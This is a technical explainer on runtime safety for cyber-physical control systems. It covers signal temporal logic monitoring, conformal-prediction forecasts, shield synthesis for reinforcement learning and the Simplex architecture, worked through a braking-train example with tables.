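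The interval can only shrink, so after one violation it may not reflect later ones. Once the train has overrun by 3 m, the upper end for "always x ≤ 100" cannot rise above −3, so a second, smaller overrun does not change it. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls this interval monitor the classic one and instead examines which moments cause a violation.

Engineers can avoid open verdicts by writing the formula about the past. For example, it can require that if a warning came 8 seconds ago, the speed has been at most 5 m/s at some point since. This formula always has a definite value at the current time, but the monitor still detects a failure at the same moment as with the original formula.

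### The stopping train in STL

A late verdict matters more when the train has little track left. In the earlier example of a bad command, the train is at 60 m and moving at 10 m/s when the network accelerates for one second, after which the train brakes as hard as it can. The obvious formula to monitor is "always x ≤ 100". A more careful one is "always x + v²/2B ≤ 100", which requires the train's invariant to hold throughout. The table gives the margin of each predicate at each second.

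| Time | Position | Speed | Margin of x ≤ 100 | Margin of x + v²/2B ≤ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 10 m/s | +40 | +15 |
| 1 s | 71 m | 12 m/s | +29 | −7 |
| 2 s | 82 m | 10 m/s | +18 | −7 |
| 3 s | 91 m | 8 m/s | +9 | −7 |
| 4 s | 98 m | 6 m/s | +2 | −7 |
| 5 s | 103 m | 4 m/s | −3 | −7 |

The margin on position turns negative about 3.4 seconds after the acceleration ends. The margin on the stopping point falls from +15 to −7 while the train is still accelerating, early enough to warn the passengers but too late for braking to help. Robustness gives a kind of early warning, since the engineer could raise an alarm whenever the margin drops below some threshold, but choosing the threshold takes the same calculation as before. At 10 m/s, one second of acceleration uses up 22 m of margin, so an alarm at 15 m would be too late.

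To reject the command in time, the formula has to include the command itself. Let u be the acceleration the network asks for:

always (u > 0 implies x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ 100).

At 60 m, with u = 2, the predicted stopping point is 107 m and the formula is violated before the train has moved. This is the guard from the controller monitor, but no proof supports it here. Whoever wrote the formula had to work out the stopping distance, the effect of a full cycle of acceleration and the worst case by hand. If they had made the mistake about gentle braking from the previous section, the STL monitor would have evaluated the wrong formula without detecting the error.

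The robustness of this formula is also odd. For an implication, it is the larger of two values, here −u = −2 and 100 − 107 = −7, so the result is −2. The sign is right, but the size is an acceleration in m/s², not the 7 metres by which the train would overrun. When a formula mixes quantities with different units, its robustness depends on how the engineer scales them.

### Logs, simulators and timed requirements

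STL is more useful where no good model exists, or where the requirement is not about a boundary in space. For example, a controller monitor cannot check the warning formula, because it compares the state with the proposed command and neither includes a warning from six seconds ago. An engineer could add a timer to the dL model and redo the proof, but in STL the requirement takes one line and applies to any train whose speed is recorded, whoever built the controller.

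The same holds for requirements that people can state but not derive from physics. One formula in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) requires a simulated robot arm to put a box in its place, show it to a human inspector on the way, and keep it below a certain speed whenever it is near the inspector.

Monitoring is also useful in simulation. Deshmukh and colleagues tested their monitor on large automotive models, whose simulations typically take hours, and on an automatic grader for an online course. The monitor could stop a run as soon as the verdict was certain, which saved 10 to 20% of the simulation time in most experiments, while monitoring added less than 1%. They also point out that optimisation programs can use robustness to find bugs. A yes/no verdict gives a search no guidance until it hits a failure, whereas a drop in robustness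 from 15 to 4 shows that the last change to the inputs brought the system closer to one.

### Predicting the rest of the journey

With a plant model, a monitor could have reached a verdict in the warning example after three seconds, because full braking from 16 m/s reaches only 6 m/s by the deadline. Predictive monitoring aims to reach similarly early verdicts using recorded data. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, train a neural network to forecast the rest of a run from what has happened so far, then compute the formula's robustness on the forecast. Because the forecast may be wrong, they use a statistical method called conformal prediction to measure how large the errors usually are.

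For the train it works like this:

1. Set aside 200 recorded journeys that played no part in training the predictor.
2. For each journey, forecast the rest from the same point in time and subtract the actual robustness from the forecast one. The result is positive if the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Sort the 200 differences. For 95% confidence, take number 191, which is 0.95 × 201 rounded up, and call it C.
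4. On the current journey, declare the formula satisfied only if the forecast robustness is greater than C.

If the current journey comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than C is therefore at least 191 in 201, just over 95%. If C is 1.5 m/s for the warning formula, a forecast that the train will reach 3 m/s passes because its margin is 2 m/s, while a forecast of 4 m/s fails because its margin is only 1 m/s. This bound holds even if the predictor is poor, but a poor predictor produces a large C, so the monitor rarely approves anything.

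Lindemann and colleagues tried this on two neural networks that keep a simulated car in its lane through a long left turn. One had learned by imitating a driver. The other used a safety function learned from expert demonstrations. For each they recorded 1,000 runs and used 700 for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. After the first ten seconds, the car had to stay within 2.25 of the centre of the lane. A second formula was a response requirement: if the car strays by more than 1.25, then within 5 seconds it must begin a 5-second stretch within 1.25. With 95% confidence requested, the results on the test runs were:

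| Requirement | Controller | Runs in which C covered the error | Runs without a false approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | Imitation | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Stay in lane | Safety function | 95 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Recover in time | Imitation | 98 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Recover in time | Safety function | 92 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

If the true rate were exactly 95%, a result of 92 or lower would occur in about one in eight such tests, so the 92 is not a contradiction.

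They also describe an indirect variant, which bounds the forecast error of the state at each future moment and then computes the worst robustness within those bounds. It can show which part of the formula is in danger, and when. It needs much more data, because the permitted 5% failure rate has to be divided among all the moments. For a simulated F-16 that must stay above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, each step gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with the 5,680 runs they had, the bound at each step is the largest error in the calibration data. With the 200 runs in the car experiment, the bounds would have been infinite.

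### How much the probability covers

The 95% is an average over all runs and calibration sets, and does not hold separately for the dangerous runs. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. Its monitor estimates the robustness of past-time formulas from small overhead images, without access to positions or speeds. Conformal prediction turns each estimate into a lower bound, and the monitor labels a moment safe if the bound is positive.

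The tests used 567 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, each 8.8 seconds long, and a 90% confidence level. The table covers requirements about the last 0.4 seconds, for one of the two monitors. The guarantee in the middle column holds for one moment picked at random from a scene, and the guarantee in the last column holds for all moments of a scene at once. The other monitor approved fewer moments in every row of the middle column, but more in two rows of the last column, including the first row, where it approved 75.4%.

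| Requirement actually held | Approved, one random moment | Approved, whole scene |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of moments | 96.9% | 64.1% |
| 96% | 85.0% | 52.0% |
| 62% | 32.6% | 4.3% |
| 40% | 21.2% | 3.6% |
| 34% (three requirements together) | 2.6% | 0.0% |

In the second row, the requirement was violated in 4% of the moments, and the monitor with the weaker guarantee approved nearly a third of those as safe. This was within its guarantee, which allows the bound to fail in 10% of moments, more than the 4% that were unsafe. The monitor with the stronger guarantee made no false approvals, but it approved only about half of the moments. A monitor that runs continuously needs the stronger guarantee. Lindemann and colleagues' theorem also requires the time of the check to be fixed in advance, so a 95% guarantee for each second's verdict doesn't give a 95% guarantee for the whole journey.

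Longer windows make the bounds looser, by an amount that depends on where the calibration happens. On simulated pedestrians at a crossroads, Hoxha and colleagues compared a network that estimates the present margins and combines them over time with one that estimates the value for the whole window directly. For a one-step window, the safety allowances were 0.21 for the first network and 0.33 for the second. For sixteen steps, they were 2.25 and 0.56. The first network's allowance must cover the worst error at any step, while the second's covers only the error in the final answer, much like the direct method of Lindemann and colleagues.

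### When conditions change

All this assumes that the current run comes from the same source as the calibration runs. That assumption can fail if the calibration runs were simulated or if the track is wetter than it was during calibration. A new version of the neural network also breaks it, because the calibration runs show how the old version drove.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, correct for a shift between the simulator and real use when the size of the shift has a known limit. They measure it by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two conditions give to any one event. If this distance is at most ε, a bound that holds with probability 80% + ε in the simulator holds with probability at least 80% in use.

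In the experiment, a simulated drone had to avoid the ground and 14 obstacles and reach its goal. The calibration runs used a reference speed of 6 and the test runs 5.9. This change gave an estimated ε of 0.172, so the corrected bound had to cover 97.2% of simulated runs to guarantee 80% coverage in the test runs. Over 50 repetitions, the share of test runs within the corrected bound centred above 80%, while the share within the ordinary bound did not. The correction also lowered every predicted robustness value, which made the monitor more cautious.

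If ε is as large as the permitted failure probability, the corrected bound is infinite and the monitor can approve nothing. For the drone, a 95% guarantee would have required a bound that covers 112.2% of simulated runs. In an earlier robot arm experiment with the same method, shifting the range of the box's starting positions by one centimetre gave an estimated ε of 0.051, which already rules out 95%. Testing at 80% confidence was therefore at least partly a necessity. A monitor with a one in five chance of wrongly approving would be useless for a passenger train.

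The correction also requires a value for ε. In the robot arm experiment, ε was estimated from 800 runs under the new conditions, but anyone who has those runs could calibrate on them directly. The correction makes more sense when an engineer sets ε by judgement, as a margin against unknown differences, though the probability is then only as reliable as that judgement. For STL rules that a program has learned from data, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate how much more or less common each kind of run is in use than in the calibration data, and weight the calibration runs accordingly. This avoids planning for the worst shift of a given size, but it also needs some data from the new conditions.

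## Shields computed from finite models

Monitors that forecast the rest of a journey depend on recorded data and offer no substitute for a command they reject. A shield also starts from a temporal-logic requirement, but combines it with a finite-state model of the plant, so a computer can work out in advance which actions are safe in each state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built such shields for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries out actions, receives rewards and learns which actions bring higher rewards. The learning phase is especially dangerous because an agent that has never overrun the end of the track has not yet learned to avoid doing so.

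### From a requirement to a game

Whether the train can still slow to 5 m/s within 8 seconds of a warning depends on its speed and on how long ago the warning came. An automaton, a small machine with finitely many states that changes state once per control cycle, keeps track of the time since the warning. It has one state for "no warning pending" and one for each number of seconds left, from 8 down to 0. Once the speed is 5 m/s or less, the automaton returns to "no warning pending". If no time is left and the train is still faster than that, the automaton enters an error state and stays there.

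Standard algorithms produce such an automaton from any safety property in linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL that counts steps instead of measuring time. A safety property is a requirement whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. "The train eventually reaches the station" is not a safety property, because no finite delay proves that the train will never arrive.

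Computing the shield also requires a finite model. Let the train's position be a whole number of metres from 0 to 100 and its speed an even number from 0 to 20 m/s. With one-second cycles and accelerations of 2 m/s², positions stay whole and speeds stay even. Braking takes a train from (x, v) to (x + v − 1, v − 2), and accelerating takes it to (x + v + 1, v + 2). A standing train that brakes stays where it is. The model has 101 × 11 = 1,111 states, plus one for "overrun". Accelerating beyond 20 m/s also counts as an overrun, since a train at 22 m/s needs 121 m to stop.

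The computer pairs every state of the train with every state of the automaton. A pair is bad if the train has overrun or the automaton is in its error state. The pairs are the positions in a game between the controller and its environment. The controller chooses an action, and the environment determines whatever the model leaves open, such as whether a warning arrives. The controller loses if the game reaches a bad pair. Treating the environment as an opponent ensures that a winning controller stays safe under every behavior the model allows.

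### Searching backwards from the bad states

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard way to solve such a game:

1. Mark every bad state as losing.
2. Mark any other state as losing if, for every action, the environment has a response that leads to a state already marked.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round marks nothing new.

The states left unmarked are the winning region W. In a state s of W, the shield allows the actions

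allowed(s) = {a : every state that can follow s under a lies in W}.

The search must end because there are only finitely many states, and the work grows in proportion to the size of the game.

For the train without warnings, the first round marks the states from which even braking leads past 100 m within one cycle. The later rounds work backwards from there:

| Round | Newly marked state, for example | After braking | After accelerating |
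|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (98, 6) | 103 m, overrun | 105 m, overrun |
| 2 | (91, 8) | (98, 6) | (100, 10) |
| 3 | (82, 10) | (91, 8) | (93, 12) |
| 4 | (71, 12) | (82, 10) | (84, 14) |

In each row, both outcomes are states that an earlier round has marked. At (60, 10), accelerating leads to (71, 12), so the shield forbids it. Braking leads to (69, 8), which the search never marks, so the shield allows it.

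The search finds no more states after ten rounds. It has marked 385 of the 1,111 states, and the other 726 are exactly those with x + v²/4 ≤ 100, although the search was not given the formula for the stopping distance. The shield allows acceleration in 543 of these 726 states. At 10 m/s it allows acceleration up to 53 m, the same limit as in the monitor derived from the dL proof.

Adding the warnings changes the result far from the end of the track. Suppose a warning arrives when the train is moving at 10 m/s. After two seconds of acceleration, the train is at 14 m/s with six seconds left, and full braking can still slow it to 2 m/s. After a third second, it would be at 16 m/s with five seconds left, and full braking could only slow it to 6 m/s. The shield therefore blocks further acceleration two seconds after the warning, whereas the interval monitor for the same STL formula gave its verdict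 after eight seconds.

On a longer track, a train at 22 m/s would be in a losing state even with no warning pending, because a warning could arrive at any moment and the train would still be moving at 6 m/s after eight seconds of braking.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre water tank in which the environment has more choice. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would raise the level from 94 litres to the 100-litre limit. The three-second rule lowers the highest level at which the valve can safely be opened.

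Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent inside the winning region always has at least one allowed action. A simpler check that tests only the next step doesn't guarantee this. If the train's check only tested whether the next position is at most 100 m, it would allow acceleration at (60, 10), and at most four seconds later the train would have no acceptable action left. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about constraint solvers, general programs that search for values satisfying a formula. A solver can find a safe replacement for a bad action, but it can't guarantee that one will exist at every later step.

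They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it forbids, there is an environment consistent with the model and all observations so far in which that action creates a risk that no later choice can remove. Both results depend on the model. For example, the model rules out the tank losing three litres in one second. If that happened, the construction would count the game as won, because it has no basis for planning further, and the shield would allow every action from then on.

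### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions, and the agent chooses from it. At (60, 10) the list contains only "brake". A post-shield receives the agent's choice, passes it on if it is allowed, and otherwise replaces it. The agent needs no information about a post-shield, so engineers can add one to a neural network that is already trained. If the network ranks its actions, the post-shield can carry out the highest-ranked one that is allowed.

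The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield matters most during training. Suppose the network selects acceleration at (60, 10), the post-shield brakes instead, and a reward follows. Training should assign that reward to braking. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options for the rejected action. Training can assign it a punishment, which discourages the network from selecting such actions but does not guarantee that it stops. Training can instead assign it the same reward, but then the network never learns to avoid such actions. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

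Pre-shielding avoids the question because the agent never makes an unsafe choice. It requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have a version that does. An algorithm guaranteed to converge on the best strategy without a shield will also do so with one, as long as the shield doesn't change during training, because the shield and the environment together form another learning problem of the same kind.

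*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared pre-shielding with post-shielding on five simulated systems, and the pre-shielded agents did better overall. In one system, where a car had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it, the pre-shielded agent had an average cost of 6,912 and the post-shielded one 11,371. Choosing better replacement actions reduced the post-shielded agent's cost only to 10,768. That agent had learned a strategy that relied on unsafe actions, so each correction disrupted it. Agents trained without a shield but with a penalty for every violation became safer as the penalty rose, though a high penalty did not guarantee safety.

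### Accepting a small risk

Treating the environment as an opponent can make a shield block every useful action. Suppose the train's brakes fail in 1% of one-second cycles, and the train keeps its speed during each failure. The game doesn't include this probability, so the opponent can make the brakes fail in every cycle. Every moving train is therefore in a losing state, and the shield never lets a train depart.

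A probabilistic shield uses the probabilities instead. Let p_h(s) be the smallest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within h cycles, starting from s. It is 1 in a bad state. In any other state p_0 is 0, and for larger h

p_h(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_{h−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the states s′ that can follow s, and P is the probability of each. The computer calculates the values for h = 1, then for h = 2, and so on. The shield allows an action if, after it, the smallest achievable probability of failure within the horizon h is at most a threshold ε.

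If the train is travelling at 10 m/s and accelerates at the 53 m mark, it reaches 64 m at 12 m/s and must then brake successfully six times in a row to stay within the limit. With a horizon long enough for the train to stop, the probability of an overrun is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%. If it accelerates at 51 m, it can still stop in time after one failure at its lowest speed, and the probability falls to 4.9%. A threshold of 0.05 therefore allows acceleration up to 51 m. A threshold of 0.01 allows it only up to 41 m, which leaves 12 m to spare, enough for any single braking failure.

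The horizon has to be finite because an event with even a small risk that recurs forever is certain to happen eventually. Könighofer and colleagues suggest using the mission length or the time a safety procedure takes.

The threshold does not limit the risk of the whole mission. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent makes four decisions, each between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. With ε = 0.1, the shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could choose safely at any remaining decisions. An agent that takes the risk all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A shield could track the risks already taken and block further ones once the total reaches a limit, but such shields are harder to compute and forbid actions because of dangers that have already passed. Könighofer and colleagues choose the shield without memory.

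### Two drone demonstrations

The same article tests both kinds of shield on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a world of square cells. The agents learned with a standard algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, so the shields were pre-shields. Each agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step.

In the first demonstration, the drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone. The shield's model treated the second drone as an opponent trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee held however that drone flew. The shielded agent never collided, even during training. On average over five training runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but the shielded agent learned in a fraction of the time because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding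 the other drone.

The second demonstration included only wind. Each cell had a wind direction, and in 5% of moves the wind pushed the drone that way. Könighofer and colleagues computed shields with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to a building. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the agents still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, the agent flew all the way around, which lowered its final reward. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned higher rewards than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0.

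Both demonstrations used environments that matched the shields' models, including the cells and wind. They measure how a shield affects learning, but they don't test what happens when the wind is stronger than modelled.

### What a grid does to continuous motion

A finite model suits a drone that jumps from cell to cell, but a real train's position and speed vary continuously. The usual solution is to divide the continuous states into cells and treat each cell as one state of the game. An action leads from cell C to cell D if it takes at least one state in C to a state in D. A cell is winning only if a single action is safe for every state in it.

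If cells are 5 m by 2 m/s, one cell covers positions from 60 to 65 m and speeds from 10 to 12 m/s. A train at the worst corner of this cell, 65 m and 12 m/s, needs 36 m to stop and would come to rest at 101 m. The whole cell is therefore losing, so the shield allows no action for a train at 60 m and 10 m/s, even though that train could stop with 15 m to spare.

The rounding also adds up over time, because after each cycle the game keeps only the cell, not the exact state. A train between 50 and 55 m at 10 to 12 m/s can always stop by 91 m. Braking for one cycle takes it to at most 66 m, which is in the cell from 65 to 70 m, so the next calculation must assume the train could be at 70 m. The following cycles raise the worst case to 80, 90, 95 and 100 m, and the last one produces an overrun, although no real train from the starting cell could get that far. On this grid, the shield accepts no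 state at 10 to 12 m/s beyond 50 m, although a train at 10 m/s can stop in time from 75 m.

This calculation gives standing trains their own cells. If the lowest cells instead cover all speeds from 0 to 2 m/s, every cell on the grid is losing. Each cell then contains a moving train so close to the far edge that it crosses into the next cell whatever it does. The next cell also contains such a train, and the game doesn't record that the first train has meanwhile stopped, so trains in the game creep forward until they overrun. A finer grid does not help, because its lowest cells still mix standing and moving trains.

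*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) shows the same failure for an object that circles an obstacle at a constant distance. The object never hits the obstacle, but on a coarse square grid every cell leads through other cells to the obstacle, so the computation finds no safe cell.

Könighofer and colleagues note in their 2022 survey that no algorithm can compute the most permissive shield for every hybrid system. Even a coarser shield can be too large to compute, since the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their 2025 article describes shields for environments with billions of states, which are possible partly because a safety model can leave out features such as the temperature or the drone's destination. A shield can also examine only the next few steps while the machine runs, but according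 to the survey, this approach has no limit on its computing time and therefore suits machines that can wait.

### Sampling the motion

A program has to choose the cells and also work out which cell leads to which. For a machine with complicated motion, an exact answer may be impossible, and computing a guaranteed overestimate is slow. Brorholt and colleagues' 2023 method simulates a few evenly spaced starting points in each cell and records where they end up.

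One test of the method used a ball that a player must keep bouncing by hitting it from above, with a decision every 0.1 seconds. The ball loses a random share of its speed at each bounce. On a grid of 3.6 million cells, with four starting points per variable, the method took 19 minutes, while a program that computes guaranteed overestimates took 41 hours on the same grid.

Sampling is faster but loses the guarantee, because it can miss a transition and the shield may then allow an action that leads to a losing cell. Brorholt and colleagues tested the shields with an agent that acts at random, because a trained agent might never attempt an unsafe action. On a coarser grid with two starting points per variable, they found an unsafe run. With four starting points, they found none in a million runs. This is good statistical evidence, but shields were meant to provide a guarantee instead.

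In another of their examples, a circuit that raises DC voltage, two starting points per variable on the coarsest grid gave a shield, while three or four gave none that covered the circuit's initial state. The shield from two starting points existed only because its samples had missed transitions, yet it passed its test without an unsafe run.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates the method. For the bouncing ball, it computed a shield with 1.43 million cells in 218 seconds. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so a second program merged them into 2,972 rectangular regions in 53 seconds, making the shield small enough for a modest on-board computer. Without a shield, an agent trained to hit the ball as rarely as possible never hit it, and the ball came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. When trained under the shield, the agent hit the ball about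 35 times in two minutes, and the ball kept bouncing in all 10,000 runs. A coarser grid gave a shield that allowed fewer actions, or no shield.

### Choosing better coordinates

A coarse grid can be enough if its lines follow the motion. For the object circling an obstacle, Brorholt and colleagues' 2024 paper replaces the horizontal and vertical coordinates with angle and distance from the centre. The distance never changes, so an object that starts in a safe cell stays in safe cells, and the collapse no longer occurs.

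The same trick works for the train. The grid can use the stopping point s = x + v²/2B and the speed, instead of the position and the speed. Braking leaves s unchanged, so a braking train stays in the same band of s until it stops, and every cell with s at most 100 m is winning, whatever the size of the cells. The state (60, 10) becomes (85, 10) and is safe again. The engineer has to know about s, which is the invariant that the dL proof needed, so choosing good coordinates takes some of the same insight as the proof.

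For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues used the ball's mechanical energy and its speed. The energy stays constant while the ball is in the air. The table shows what the new coordinates saved:

| System | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
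| Pole balanced on a cart | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

They matched the grids in each row by eye so that the shields looked similar, and agents trained under the new shield did better in every case. The choice of coordinates matters even within one system. For the ball, energy and height give a shield with no safe cells, because their values can be the same whether the ball is rising or falling.

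For the pole on a cart, they knew of no quantity that stays constant. They computed a rough shield that is safe for only three steps, fitted a curve to its boundary and measured the pole's state by its distance from that curve. This is the most promising result for poorly understood systems, but it comes from one example with two variables.

### Requirements about numbers

When a requirement involves numbers directly, a program can group the values by the distinctions that matter to the requirement. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) does this for an extension of LTL whose formulas can contain comparisons such as y ≤ x.

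In their example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the controller answers with a whole number y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is at least 10, the current y must be at most x. The infinitely many values of x fall into three groups, according to which comparisons can hold together. If x is at least 10, y can be above 9 and still at most x. If x is 9, y is above 9 exactly when it is above x. If x is 8 or less, y can be above x without being above 9. The program replaces each comparison with a yes/no variable, adds a formula that describes which combinations are possible in each group, and solves the resulting finite game.

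Suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and a neural network outputs 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The shield leaves the first four outputs unchanged. At the fifth step, y must be above 9 because the previous input was 5, and at most 10 because the current input is 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only number that satisfies both constraints.

This avoids the rounding losses of a grid. But each comparison uses values from a single moment, while the train's motion links its position now to its position a second later. An engineer could write the guard on acceleration into the formula, as in STL, but would have to derive the guard by hand. Shields built on a dL control envelope take the guard from the proof instead.

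### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

The train's model included speed in its state. An engineer would have to add more variables by hand to enforce further limits, such as one on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) instead calculate these quantities from past positions. Positions of 71, 82 and 91 m at one-second intervals give average speeds of 11 and 9 m/s, and so an acceleration of −2 m/s². A fourth position gives the jerk.

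In general, a limit on the k-th difference of position (speed is the first, acceleration the second) involves k + 1 consecutive positions. A shield decides before the last one is known and tests every position the environment could produce, so it needs to store only the latest k positions, including the current one.

Cano and colleagues also prove that, for k of at least 2, some requirements can't be met by storing fewer than k positions. In their construction, the environment reveals a yes or no, and the controller passes through k − 1 identical-looking cells and then must repeat the answer. A controller that stores only the last k − 1 positions has just those cells in memory by then, so it has no record of the answer. This is a worst case, and a particular speed or jerk limit may need less memory.

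Long histories make the game large. The simplest method stores k + 1 positions and solves an ordinary safety game. The direct method stores k. A third method works level by level: it first solves the game for positions, then adds the speed limit, then the acceleration limit, and at each level it drops every history whose recent part has already lost. Cano and colleagues prove that this gives the same shield. They timed all three for a simulated car on a two-dimensional grid, on a laptop, and stopped each run after 60 seconds:

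| Grid | Quantities limited | Simplest method | Direct | Level by level | Histories dropped at the last level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 | 3 | 39.7 s | 1.9 s | 1.4 s | 0% |
| 20 × 20, tight limits | 5 | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.5 s | 90% |
| 20 × 20, other limits | 5 | 46.5 s | 5.4 s | 6.5 s | 59% |
| 540 × 120 | 4 | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s | 90% |
| 540 × 120, faster car | 4 | over 60 s | over 60 s | over 60 s | 0% |

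The level-by-level method helps most when the lower limits already exclude many histories. In the last row they excluded none, and no method finished in time. These times cover computing the shield once, before the car drives. If the limits or the model change, the shield has to be recomputed, unless it is one of those that can adapt to new knowledge.

In simulation, cars approaching a wall or an obstacle drove more slowly, turned more gently and took longer to finish as the shield limited more quantities. A shield that limited only speed let the car exceed the acceleration and jerk limits, because exceeding them did not count as a loss in the game used to compute the shield.

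## Simplex switching to a verified controller

To compute a shield, a program has to work out for every state whether any choice of actions can keep the machine safe. In the Simplex architecture, engineers choose one simple controller as a backup, and the system only has to check, while the machine runs, whether that controller could still take over safely.

### A way to try out new software

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented Simplex as a way to install new control software while a machine keeps running. Its example was a system that uses plasma to deposit thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha, one of the designers of Simplex, generalised the idea in 2001. Foo's summary in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* is that building several different versions of a program can make a system more or less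 reliable, and that the system needs a simple, dependable component that can perform the critical functions by itself. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sorting a list illustrates the Simplex principle. A fast but untested program sorts the list, and a few lines of code check that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the result fails the check, a slow and simple program sorts the list again. The final result is correct whatever the fast program does. A machine is harder to protect because it can't undo a bad command, so the check has to come before the command is carried out.

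A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally controls the machine. The baseline controller performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over within a certain set of states, called the recoverable region. In every cycle, the decision module checks whether the machine would stay in that region under the advanced controller, and if not, it switches to the baseline.

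As with other safety filters, the guarantee holds whatever the network does, so its developers can retrain or replace it without changing the safety proof. The baseline can be simple because it doesn't have to do the job well; the train's baseline, for example, only has to brake. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, point out that the effort of building their decision module does not depend on the advanced controller's complexity. They also criticise much of the Simplex literature for taking a verified baseline and a correct switching rule for granted. The guarantee depends on finding the recoverable region, which is the hard part.

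### Which states the baseline can rescue

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable region as the largest set of safe states that the baseline never leaves once it is in control. For the braking train, this is x + v²/4 ≤ 100, which is also the shield's winning region, so relying on one baseline rules out no state that the shield would allow. For some other machines, the recoverable region is smaller than the winning region. For example, a baseline that only brakes can't save a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop but could still steer around it.

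Calculating the region takes more work when the baseline steers or balances. Suppose a delivery robot must stay within 1 m of its path. Let e be its sideways distance from the path in metres and w its sideways speed. The baseline steers so that the sideways acceleration is −e − w, which pulls the robot back toward the path and damps the motion.

A Lyapunov function is a kind of energy for such a system. It is zero when the robot moves exactly along the path, positive otherwise, and it falls as long as the baseline is in control. For a linear system like this one, solving a standard matrix equation gives such a function:

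V = 1.5e² + ew + w².

Differentiating V and inserting the baseline's acceleration gives V′ = −e² − w², which is negative unless e and w are both zero. A robot that starts with V ≤ c therefore keeps V ≤ c under the baseline. The largest region V ≤ c that fits between e = −1 and e = 1 has c = 1.25, so the decision module can test a state by checking whether V ≤ 1.25.

This test takes little computation but is cautious, because the ellipse V ≤ 1.25 doesn't match the shape of the true recoverable region. When the robot is on its path, the ellipse allows a sideways speed of up to 1.12 m/s, but solving the equation of motion shows that the baseline could keep the robot within 1 m of the path at initial sideways speeds of up to 1.83 m/s.

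Offline reachability analysis can find more of the recoverable region. A program takes a small box of starting states and computes a set that contains every state the machine can reach from there under the baseline controller. If this set avoids all unsafe states and ends up inside a region already proved safe, every state in the box is recoverable. The program has to round its sets outwards at each step, and the rounding accumulates, so it may miss some recoverable states.

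*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016) moves part of this calculation to runtime, which can identify recoverable states outside the ellipse. For example, when the robot is on its path but moving sideways at 1.2 m/s, V = 1.44, which is outside the ellipse. The baseline brings V below 1.25 within 0.2 seconds, when the robot is only about 0.2 m off its path, so the state is recoverable. For a balancing pendulum with a motor of limited strength, the combined method more than doubled the size of the verifiable region. It also ran on ARM processors and small Atmel microcontrollers.

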